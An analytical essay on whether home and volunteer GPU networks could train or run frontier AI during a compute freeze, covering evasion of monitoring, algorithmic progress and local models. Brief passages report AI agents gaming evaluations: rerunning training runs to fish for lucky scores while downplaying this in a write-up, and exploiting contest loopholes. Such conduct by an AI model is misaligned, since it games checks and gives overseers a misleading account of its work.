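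On the other hand, graphics cards have improved a lot since 2020. If 280,000 people with typical RTX gaming computers joined a training run today, they would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% of nominal speed. Dividing by 12 for the losses leaves roughly 10²⁵, half of GPT-4's training compute. Most volunteers' cards wouldn't have enough memory to be useful, but even if they all did, a second Folding@home would be several years behind the frontier.

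It would also need a cause as popular as fighting a pandemic. Some people would certainly lend a graphics card to an AI project that belonged to everyone, and a ban might make a few of them keener. But Folding@home had practically no opponents. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others helped it expand its servers, and dozens of companies helped publicize it. Even with that help, Inter Press Service reported, the servers were overloaded and the project ran out of simulations to hand out. Companies like these would hardly help with a training run that their governments had forbidden.

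Enthusiasm also fades. By the summer of 2020 the project's output had dropped, and volunteers in *Over 2 exaflops!* suggested hot rooms, air-conditioning bills and worn-out components as reasons. People contributing to a frontier training run would have to put up with these problems for a year or more.

### What payment can assemble

People will contribute far more hardware if someone pays them. In cryptocurrency mining, computers compete to guess a number, and whoever guesses it first receives new coins. Using the Bitcoin network's total speed and one mining company's costs, Epoch AI estimates that the network's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt and could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

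But Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, and most of those chips are in industrial facilities. Bitcoin therefore shows how much people will invest when a network pays them, but not whether they would lend their gaming computers.

Ethereum is a better comparison. According to Neumueller of Cambridge University, people mined it mostly on graphics cards until September 15, 2022, when the currency switched to a system that needs no mining (the Merge). Nobody counted the cards, but there are two reasonable ways to estimate their number.

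*Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022) reports that the Ethereum network was making 871 trillion guesses per second the day before the Merge, and that an RTX 3090 Ti, one of the best graphics cards of the time, could make 132 million per second. If graphics cards did all the mining, there must have been at least 6.6 million of them.

The second starts from electricity. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, estimates that the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022, with a range from 2.3 to 4.6. The median card in thousands of miners' reports drew 109 watts, or about 145 after adding cooling, grid losses and the rest of the computer. That implies

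3.3 × 10⁹ watts ÷ 145 watts per card ≈ 23 million cards.

The number had probably fallen to around 17 million by the Merge. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) also gives roughly 20 million, without a source. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports that miners bought an estimated 14 million cards in the 18 months to March 2022, which is consistent with a total of that size. The 20 million figure could be off by half, but it is accurate enough for a comparison with AI.

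Twenty million of today's typical RTX cards could do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year with no losses. If losses cut that by a factor of 12, the cards could still match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about eight months, and that of the largest training run of late 2026 in about five years. Paying people to contribute this many cards might therefore bring a home network close to the frontier, but only if the frontier didn't advance in the meantime.

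But most of the Ethereum cards weren't in ordinary gaming computers. McDonald looked at about 70,000 machines in one mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Machines with a single card made up nearly a third of the total but did only 3% of the mining, while those with around six cards or more did 74%. The owners of these larger machines had bought cards to mine, though many may still have been hobbyists. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* describes most of the network as small-scale and individual miners. If the pool was typical, single-card machines accounted for roughly 600,000 of the 20 million cards, about twice as many as Folding@home had at its peak.

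This helps the organizers in one way, because several cards in one machine can exchange data much faster than cards in separate homes. It also means that they would have to pay enough to persuade people to buy hardware. Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022), which works out to about $900 per card. No organizer had to raise that money, because the network created new coins and speculators bought them. A training network could issue a coin too, but buyers would have to believe that it would be worth something, and a coin that paid for illegal AI training would be hard to sell on any law-abiding exchange.

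Most miners stopped when the payments ended. A month after the Merge, two smaller currencies that used the same kind of mining had only about a fifth of Ethereum's former computing power between them. Some cards moved to AI. Salad, which pays gamers for the use of their computers, began with mining and now sells their computing time to businesses that want to run AI models. It has over 60,000 cards active each day, according to Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026), but it would have to grow 300-fold to match Ethereum's former mining network.

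Electricity would be a large part of the cost. An RTX 5090 running at full power all year uses about $500 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and many households pay more than that. At the same rate, the 2.3 million cards for a run like Grok 4 would use about $1.2 billion of electricity a year. The 18 million cards for the late-2026 run would draw 10 gigawatts, three times as much as Ethereum at its peak. In one year they would use about 90 terawatt-hours, about 50% more than McDonald's best estimate for Ethereum mining over its seven-year history. Cards that spent much of their time waiting would use less.

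### Machines that drop out and people who cheat

In both Folding@home and mining, each computer can work alone. If a volunteer switches off their computer halfway through a simulation, the project can give the simulation to somebody else, and if a miner leaves, the others are barely affected.

Training is easier to disrupt when each copy of a model is spread over many homes. If a copy takes 500 cards and each owner turns the computer off once a day on average, the copy loses a card about every three minutes. Other machines have to take over the missing layers immediately, so the organizers must keep spares with up-to-date parameters. A slow card also holds up everything that passes through it unless the organizers give it less work.

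Epoch AI considers these problems expensive to engineer around but solvable. The Pluralis-8B run supports that view on a small scale, since it survived more than 600 departures. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that could reorganize themselves without a central server, where newcomers would get what they need from other participants. When they wrote, nobody had built a fully decentralized network of this kind for training.

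Cheating is harder to deal with in a paid training network than in a volunteer one. A Folding@home volunteer gains nothing by sending in false results. Cryptocurrency miners would profit from faking results, but they can't because anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly. A participant in a paid training run could save electricity by sending back made-up corrections and still get paid, and checking the corrections exactly would mean repeating the work.

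Spot checks like those in the Covenant-72B run use less computing power, and Lidin and colleagues regard that run as proof that open participation can work at large scale. But the run had at most 20 participants per round. With thousands, the organizers would need many more checks, which would use more of the network's computing power.

Under a training halt, some participants might also want the run to fail. Government agents or worried citizens could join an open network as easily as anyone else and send updates that each did a little damage. Epoch AI doesn't expect trust problems to prevent large runs, but it was considering networks that nobody was trying to stop.

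### How fast the gap could close

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4. Frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI gives a range of four to six. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of about four each year, and would close in

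log 1,000 ÷ log (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half, which leads it to conclude that decentralized training won't catch up this decade.

If a freeze held the frontier still, the same growth would close the same gap much sooner:

log 1,000 ÷ log 20 ≈ 2.3 years.

The gap has since widened to about 8,000-fold, measured between Covenant-72B and the extrapolated largest run of late 2026. At 20-fold growth a year, closing it would take three years.

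Such growth is unlikely to last that long. Epoch AI compares the largest active network in 2025 with Folding@home, which relies on volunteers, and Bitcoin, which pays the owners of its machines, and infers that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. If they also trained for longer, they could do runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. A 50-fold increase would leave them 20-fold short of Grok 4, while a 5,000-fold increase would take them well past it, though not quite to the largest run of late 2026. Whether the networks got anywhere near the frontier would therefore depend on whether the machines came from volunteers or paid owners.

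Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could continue for three to six years. That seems too long by its own numbers, since growth of 20-fold a year would reach the 5,000-fold limit in 2.8 years. Better hardware might raise that limit in the meantime.

Growth also seems to have slowed. The 20-fold rate began with tiny projects in 2020, when it was easy to make each project many times larger than the last. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used about eight times as much computation. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are not much evidence, but at that rate the networks would need five or six years to close an 8,000-fold gap if the frontier stopped advancing, and would never close it if the frontier kept growing at its current pace.

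A bigger problem with the 2.3-year figure is that these networks have grown by using data-center chips. A construction moratorium would let them keep using those chips, but the frontier would keep advancing. A training halt strict enough to stop the frontier would put most of the chips under monitoring. The calculation assumes both a stationary frontier and an unrestricted supply of data-center chips, and hardly any realistic freeze would provide both.

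The best starting point for gaming cards is Pluralis-8B, which used 1/130,000 as much computation as the largest run of late 2026. Only some of Pluralis-8B's computation came from gaming cards. Growth of 20-fold a year would close this gap in about four years, and fivefold growth would close it in a little over seven. But the organizers would have to recruit millions of new participants, and governments could watch them do it.

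### Who would notice

An open project has to advertise for volunteers, so a government would find out about it no later than they did. Folding@home gained its 400,000 devices in two weeks because newspapers, companies and YouTube channels told people about it. It also published its totals, which outsiders studied. In the summer of 2020 someone on the forum noticed that the number of Nvidia cards had nearly doubled in two weeks, all on computers running Linux, and wondered whether Nvidia had connected a test facility.

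Paying people would attract attention in other ways. When miners were buying cards in 2021, the average desktop card sold for $1,056, and for a while buyers could hardly find one except secondhand. Organizers trying to get ten million cards quickly would cause another shortage, and retailers and gamers would ask why.

A covert project would have to recruit its participants privately and trust all of them. If only one person in 10,000 would report it, a group of 100 people would have about a 1% chance of containing an informant, but a network of two million people would contain about 200. Even if the true rate were ten times lower, there would be about 20. Alexander's argument that nobody could secretly enlist hundreds of millions of machines therefore also applies to two million, as long as they belong to different people.

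In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for frontier models, which makes them fairly easy to monitor even if they spread a run over many sites. This argument is persuasive for companies but doesn't apply to households. The same article cites Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who considered frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's later review was more optimistic about training over slow connections, so the difficulty of recruiting people quietly is the stronger reason to expect that a government would notice. The Transformer article also warns that the shift toward reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute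 Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), written for MIRI, examines whether developers could evade the rules by spreading out their hardware, and recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

A government that notices a network may still be unable to stop it. Kryś and colleagues worry that a network with no central server would have no off switch and nobody obviously responsible for it. Cryptocurrency offers some evidence for this. China, a major center of mining, banned it in spring 2021, but Ethereum's power use did not peak until a year later. Some of the big Chinese operations seem to have moved abroad. If only one country banned home training, the work might likewise continue elsewhere, but participants would have far fewer places to go if all the major countries banned it. Governments would also have time to act, because a home network would probably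 need a year or more for a large run and the public would know about it from the start. Today's networks also have companies behind them, with offices and employees.

A state could hide much more computing power than a group of hobbyists could, but it would have little use for gaming computers. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the Plan A deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant quotes the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On paper that equals about seven million RTX 5090s, several times more than people appear to own. The diverted chips would also be in a few places, run by staff who could be sworn to secrecy. A government that had refused to join the deal could recruit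 gamers openly, but it could also build data centers.

A hobby group could stay secret by staying small. A hundred friends with one RTX 5090 each could do at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, about half the compute used to train Covenant-72B and less than a ten-thousandth of that used in the largest training run of late 2026. They could not train a frontier model with current methods. But in about a month they could do 2 × 10²² FLOP, which Byrnes thinks would be enough to train human-level AI with a better algorithm. If someone found that algorithm, the organizers would no longer need a large crowd, which would be bound to include informants.

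## Whether algorithms would keep improving without more data centers

With today's methods, home machines would stay far behind the frontier, so anyone who expects them to catch up is counting on better algorithms. Most of the disagreement about home computers is over how fast algorithms would improve during a freeze. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, then after about 11 years one RTX 5090 could train the equivalent of Grok 4 in a year. If a freeze slowed that progress to a quarter of its pace, the wait would be about 44 years.

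### How fast the required computation has been falling

Researchers compare two training methods by how much computation each needs to reach the same result. If the old method takes C FLOP and the new one takes C ÷ f, the gain is f. With a gain of ten, a hundred chips can do in a month what used to take a thousand.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data from hundreds of language models to estimate the gain across the whole field. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Their total for the period is the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain.

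Byrnes compares this with two other estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A study of the cost of using open models found an improvement of about threefold a year after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable summary of the past, though MIRI's estimates of 16- to 60-fold are much higher, and Byrnes's own estimate for the core learning algorithm is much lower.

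The estimates differ partly because people count different things. The most common ones, for example, cover pretraining but not reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

### How long one card would have to wait

Grok 4 took about 190,000 RTX 5090 card-years. For a single card to do the job in a year, the computation has to fall by a factor of 190,000. At threefold a year, that takes

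log 190,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 11 years.

The table shows the wait at other rates and with larger collections of hardware. At a quarter of the threefold pace, researchers need four years to make the gains that used to take one.

| Yearly fall in computation | One RTX 5090 | 16 H100s (about 75 cards) | 1,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Threefold | 11 years | 7 years | 5 years |
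| Half the threefold pace (1.7-fold) | 22 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| A quarter of the threefold pace (1.3-fold) | 44 years | 29 years | 19 years |

The middle column shows the cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unsupervised. A thousand 5090s would cost about $2 million at their launch price, which a small company could afford. The last column assumes no wasted work, which is much closer to true for cards in one building than for cards in a thousand homes.

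Starting from the largest training run of late 2026 instead of Grok 4 adds about two years to each figure in the threefold row and seven or eight to each in the bottom row. Better cards would shorten the wait, especially if algorithms improve slowly. If cards kept getting about 11% faster each year, as they did between the 4090 and the 5090, an 11-year wait would fall to 10 years and a 44-year wait to 32.

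Memory could lengthen the wait further, because the new methods would also have to fit Grok 4's abilities into the few billion parameters that a 5090 can train, and methods that save compute don't always save memory.

By the end, the card would have matched a model from July 2025. Under a construction moratorium, companies would have used the same methods in their data centers and kept their lead. The card would have reached the frontier only after a training halt, and the next year's improvement would then take it past the frontier.

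### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these figures depend on whether the threefold pace would continue during a freeze. That estimate comes from years when the computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and that growth may have produced some of the gain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, uses a simple formula that helps here:

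capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

A new method that raises b improves models of every size by the same amount, while one that raises k improves large models more than small ones. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone* assumes that all progress comes from raising b. If some of it comes from raising k, anyone with a fixed budget gains less than the usual figures, and those with small budgets gain the least.

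Gundlach and colleagues tested this with very small language models, of at most 29 million parameters. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, and also removed later improvements from the Transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than half. Their effects also overlapped, so the total gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other studies' estimates for factors the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the figure from Ho and colleagues.

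The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and would have been 352-fold at 2023 budgets, even for an early version of the Transformer. This growth required no new inventions, only training bigger models, which a training halt would prevent.

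By 2023, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text accounted for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits would make some improvements useless because no available machine would be big enough to benefit from them. Other improvements would be hard to discover, since a method that works well at large scale can look mediocre in a small test.

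For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study suggests a gain of only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is 1.3-fold a year, or a quarter of the threefold pace on a log scale, so the bottom row of the table roughly matches how fast very small models have improved.

But a gaming card can also train larger models. An RTX 5090 running for a year provides 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 260,000 times the compute of those runs and a fifth of the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Most of the large-scale gains they describe would already work for one person willing to run the card that long. Their study gives little reason to think that home machines can't use past discoveries, but more reason to doubt that new ones would come as quickly.

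Some evidence also counts against the study. Ho and colleagues tried letting newer methods benefit more from scale, and found that this barely changed how well their formula fit the data. But this doesn't settle the question, because newer models in their data were usually larger too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of date and size. A controlled experiment is better evidence about the switch to Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from tiny models to ones that used many thousands of times more computation, and they say the exact multipliers could be sensitive to how well LSTMs scale.

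A critic raised a different problem in an online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matches the later Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the computation, even though it used the older, less efficient balance between model size and amount of training text. The critic found no obvious explanation in the Gopher paper. The reply was that the studies cover only innovations up to early 2023, which would answer a complaint about recent models, but Gopher falls within that period. Better training text might explain the result, but Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on that. If better data explains much of past progress, a freeze might slow progress less than their results suggest, because anyone can download a good dataset once it is published.

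### Research with a fixed number of chips

In the debate over the Sanders moratorium, Oliver Habryka guessed that AI progress would fall to about a quarter of its speed if computing power stopped growing. He thought around half of algorithmic progress, maybe a bit more, depended on hardware growth. He didn't explain the rest of his estimate, but a quarter is the result if algorithms and growing compute each account for half of AI progress. A freeze would then remove the half that comes from compute and about half of the progress that comes from algorithms.

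On that reading, algorithmic progress alone would slow to half speed. Home machines never had a growing data center, so their wait would be the 22 years in the table rather than 44.

Someone from the AI Futures Project then used the group's forecasting model to examine the question, with director Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

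| Growth of compute | Automated coder | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 would lengthen the wait for the automated coder from about three years to twelve, a ratio that matches Habryka's guess of a quarter. But a freeze in 2029 would delay it by only one year.

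The same person worked through a simplified version by hand to show where the slowdown comes from. The model assumes that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, a figure based partly on interviews and surveys. A hundred times as many coders, by contrast, would make it only two or three times as productive. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold, and the project expected both to slow somewhat by 2030. With those rates, growing compute makes research about 1.4 times as productive each year, and growing staff about 1.15 times. The share that comes from compute is

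log 1.4 ÷ (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 70%.

Ending the growth of compute therefore removes 70% of the growth in research effort. The effect is gradual because researchers keep the chips they have and lose only those they would have gained later. Software progress slows toward 30% of its normal pace over many years. In the 2027 case, it averages about half its normal pace over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which halves overall progress again.

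A freeze in 2029 has less effect because companies would have had two more years to add chips, and by then the automated coder would be only a little over a year away.

These calculations describe a worldwide construction moratorium that also stops companies from putting better chips into old buildings. A training halt would take away most of the chips that researchers use for large experiments. By the model's rule, someone with a tenth of the compute makes progress 2.5 times more slowly. Someone with a thousandth would be about 16 times (2.5³) slower, and it would take more than 170 years for one gaming card to match Grok 4 if chips didn't improve. The rule wasn't meant for such extreme cuts, and home researchers would begin with everything already published. But it suggests that a quarter of the current pace is a poor estimate of progress during a training halt, and that the pace could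 be much slower.

### What the shorter forecasts change

The default date in that calculation is already outdated. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after adding ways to forecast automation from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue.

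The big change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

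If they are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come months before automation, rather than three years before. It would then resemble the 2029 freeze in the older calculation, which added about one year before the automated coder and a few more afterward. The nine-year delay comes from a forecast that its makers have abandoned.

The METR study is weaker evidence about what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But if experiment compute is still growing about threefold a year, as the AI Futures Project's figures indicate, a shortage might not show up until that growth stopped. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds,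 but that extrapolation also comes from a company that was not under a freeze.

Something other than labor may be holding research back. METR mentions Anthropic's report that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. But progress has only doubled. Some of the extra code may be of little value, but the gap could also arise because people and AIs have to wait for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, no amount of extra coding labor can make research more than 15 times as productive, because experiments eventually become the limit.

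How much automated researchers would help home machines depends heavily on where they run. Under a construction moratorium, they would work in company data centers and mostly increase the frontier's lead over home machines. MIRI's training halt would let existing models keep running, so any automated researchers that existed when it began would still be available. Those may be much better if the halt starts in 2028 than if it starts today.

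### AI researchers with one H100

During a training halt, a researcher might still have help from a capable AI but only a small cluster for experiments. MIRI would ban this research, so the researcher would be breaking the rules or living under weaker ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested almost exactly this situation by giving AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and 40 hours on a single H100 for each. An RTX 5090 would take about eight days to do as much work, if the problem fit into its memory.

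The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the job under the same conditions, with at least two per problem. They then measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human score on each problem.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less than the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the H100, and a human attempt cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

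If that trend carried over to large-scale research, better choice of experiments could more than replace the chips lost to a freeze. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, while a freeze would take away only two- or threefold growth in experiment compute. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model and got results they call naive extrapolations. The chance that better research judgment alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

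They also tried their trend in a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that gives the conditions under which AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress by itself. If AI did all the research, it could do so under most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to people, it could do so only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, in an extreme case, automated researchers might produce far better algorithms that would bring no benefit until someone had enough training compute to use them.

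There are several reasons not to expect a 16-fold gain every year. The models' efficiency is improving much faster than the quality of their final results, which has doubled only about every 14.6 months. All eight problems had a quick, reliable way to score answers, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance.

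Each doubling in the trend also happened because a company trained a better model, which nobody could legally do under a training halt. The person with the small cluster would be stuck with whatever advantage the last legal model gave. Making that model think for longer might help a little. Opus 5.0 became about 1.4 times as efficient when it had to either write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments or wait for the current one to finish, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

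The 40 hours on an H100 cover only the experiments. Opus 5.5, which designs them, runs in Anthropic's data centers. Someone relying entirely on private hardware would need an open-weight model good enough to replace Opus 5.5 and enough GPUs to run it, in addition to the GPU for the experiments.

It is also unclear whether these models can invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known components, some changed a component, and none introduced a truly new one. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the most efficient runs found nothing new either. But the same was true of the human submissions, so this may only show that 40 hours of computing time is too little for people or models to invent much.

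*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that did require invention. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on a single chip. Their methods were to be judged against a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes, published too late to appear in either model's training data.

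GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by borrowing from older methods, and Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. This practice is especially harmful when computing power is scarce, because it uses up experiments without teaching the researcher anything. Having the idea was not the only obstacle, since newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still couldn't fully match its results.

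The findings of *TasteVal* and the Epoch AI test are compatible. As of late 2026, the best models can get more out of a small experimental budget than human experts when someone has set the problem and provided a score. They are much worse at devising their own methods, and home machines would need new methods to close a gap of five orders of magnitude. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Relying on this weakness for long would be unwise unless a training halt stopped the next models from being trained.

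### Whether scarcity would make researchers thriftier

One participant in the debate over the moratorium worried that a freeze would backfire. Companies can now improve their models easily by buying more chips. Without that option, the same researchers might put all their effort into efficiency, which is what home machines need. Another participant partly agreed, arguing that researchers today sensibly choose the work that yields the most insight per month, even if it uses a lot of compute. With less compute, this participant argued, they would choose differently and learn more from each experiment, so progress would still slow, but by less than it seems.

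The best evidence for this is a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a set level of performance as fast as possible, always on eight H100s. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* reports that between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold improvement, or about 6.5-fold a year, on hardware that MIRI's agreement would leave unsupervised. A single RTX 5090 might now finish the same training in about an hour if the same techniques worked on it.

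A few dozen people with no growth in computing power therefore improved their results more than threefold a year for almost two years. Some of their ideas have also been used in frontier-scale models, so small experiments can produce methods that are useful in large ones. But the contest measures time rather than FLOP, so a trick that keeps the chips busier counts as much as a better algorithm. The participants could also tune everything for one tiny model and one target. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap and that the biggest ones depend on scale, so there is no reason to expect the same tricks to produce a 31-fold gain in a model a thousand times larger.

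AI agents had set four of the records by April 2026. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with a small image classifier, Fable found new ideas, while the earlier models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules. METR (2026) cautions that reports of AI contributions to AI research favor the successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them. Even so, small training contests need little compute and are easy to score, so AI could soon do this kind of research in large amounts on home machines.

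How much effort would go into efficiency depends on the kind of freeze. Under a construction moratorium, the kind in which home machines matter least, companies would have a stronger incentive to improve efficiency than they do today. Computing power would be scarce, and a company that halved the cost of training would profit across its whole fleet of chips. Home users could also use the new methods if anyone published or leaked them, but the companies would gain far more. Under a training halt, nobody could legally sell a large model trained with a better method, so most of the money for finding one would disappear. The work would fall to academics, hobbyists and anyone planning to violate the halt.

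## Running and adapting existing models at home

People who only want to use an existing model can skip the training and nearly all of the computation. Take a model with 27 billion parameters that learned from 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its size. Training it would take about 1,900 RTX 5090 card-years, but running it takes a single card. At 4 bits per parameter the model fills about 15 gigabytes, all of which the card has to read from its memory for every token it writes. The top speed is therefore about

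1,792 gigabytes per second ÷ 15 gigabytes per token ≈ 120 tokens per second,

much faster than anyone reads. The owner doesn't need a network or anyone else's help.

A home project needs much less hardware to add to proliferation risk than to add to frontier risk, because it only has to let one more person run a capable model rather than outdo the best data centers.

A single graphics card limits how much its owner can do. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's parameters doesn't spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running thousands of copies takes specialized chips that most people can't afford.

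### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models overall. To work out how large a model would fit, it allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 gigabytes for the data a model stores while processing an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 gigabytes for other software. That left room for about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on a 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits and another to the scores of the best models overall, and measured the time gap between the lines.

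The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, including those two. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Consistent with this, the lag was 12.4 months on its fourth measure, LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The 8,000-token limit also favors home machines. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens before they answer, and the extra memory this takes would leave a 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters.

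Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, had no newer estimate for gaming cards as of October 2026. For open-weight models of any size, including those far too big for a gaming card, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. A one-year lag is still a reasonable guess for models small enough to run at home when they answer short questions.

The lag could be much longer on difficult work. In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at a conference for AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and U.S. government testers found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. If the forecast is right, gaming cards will reach that level around the end of 2027 or later, at least two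 years after the frontier did. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to expressing the gap between open and closed models as a single number, because that hides which capabilities the open models have.

The best model for one gaming card in late 2026 is probably one of two from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3.8-27B, from August, is a coding model sized for a single graphics card. Nvidia tested it on an RTX 5090 and calls it "frontier quality", but Nvidia has an interest in praising it because it sells the card. Qwen4-35B-A3B should be considerably faster because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. It came out on December 4, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI program that runs on an older Qwen model. It is too new for anyone to know how good it is. American companies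 also release small models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August, can run on a single computer, according to *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026).

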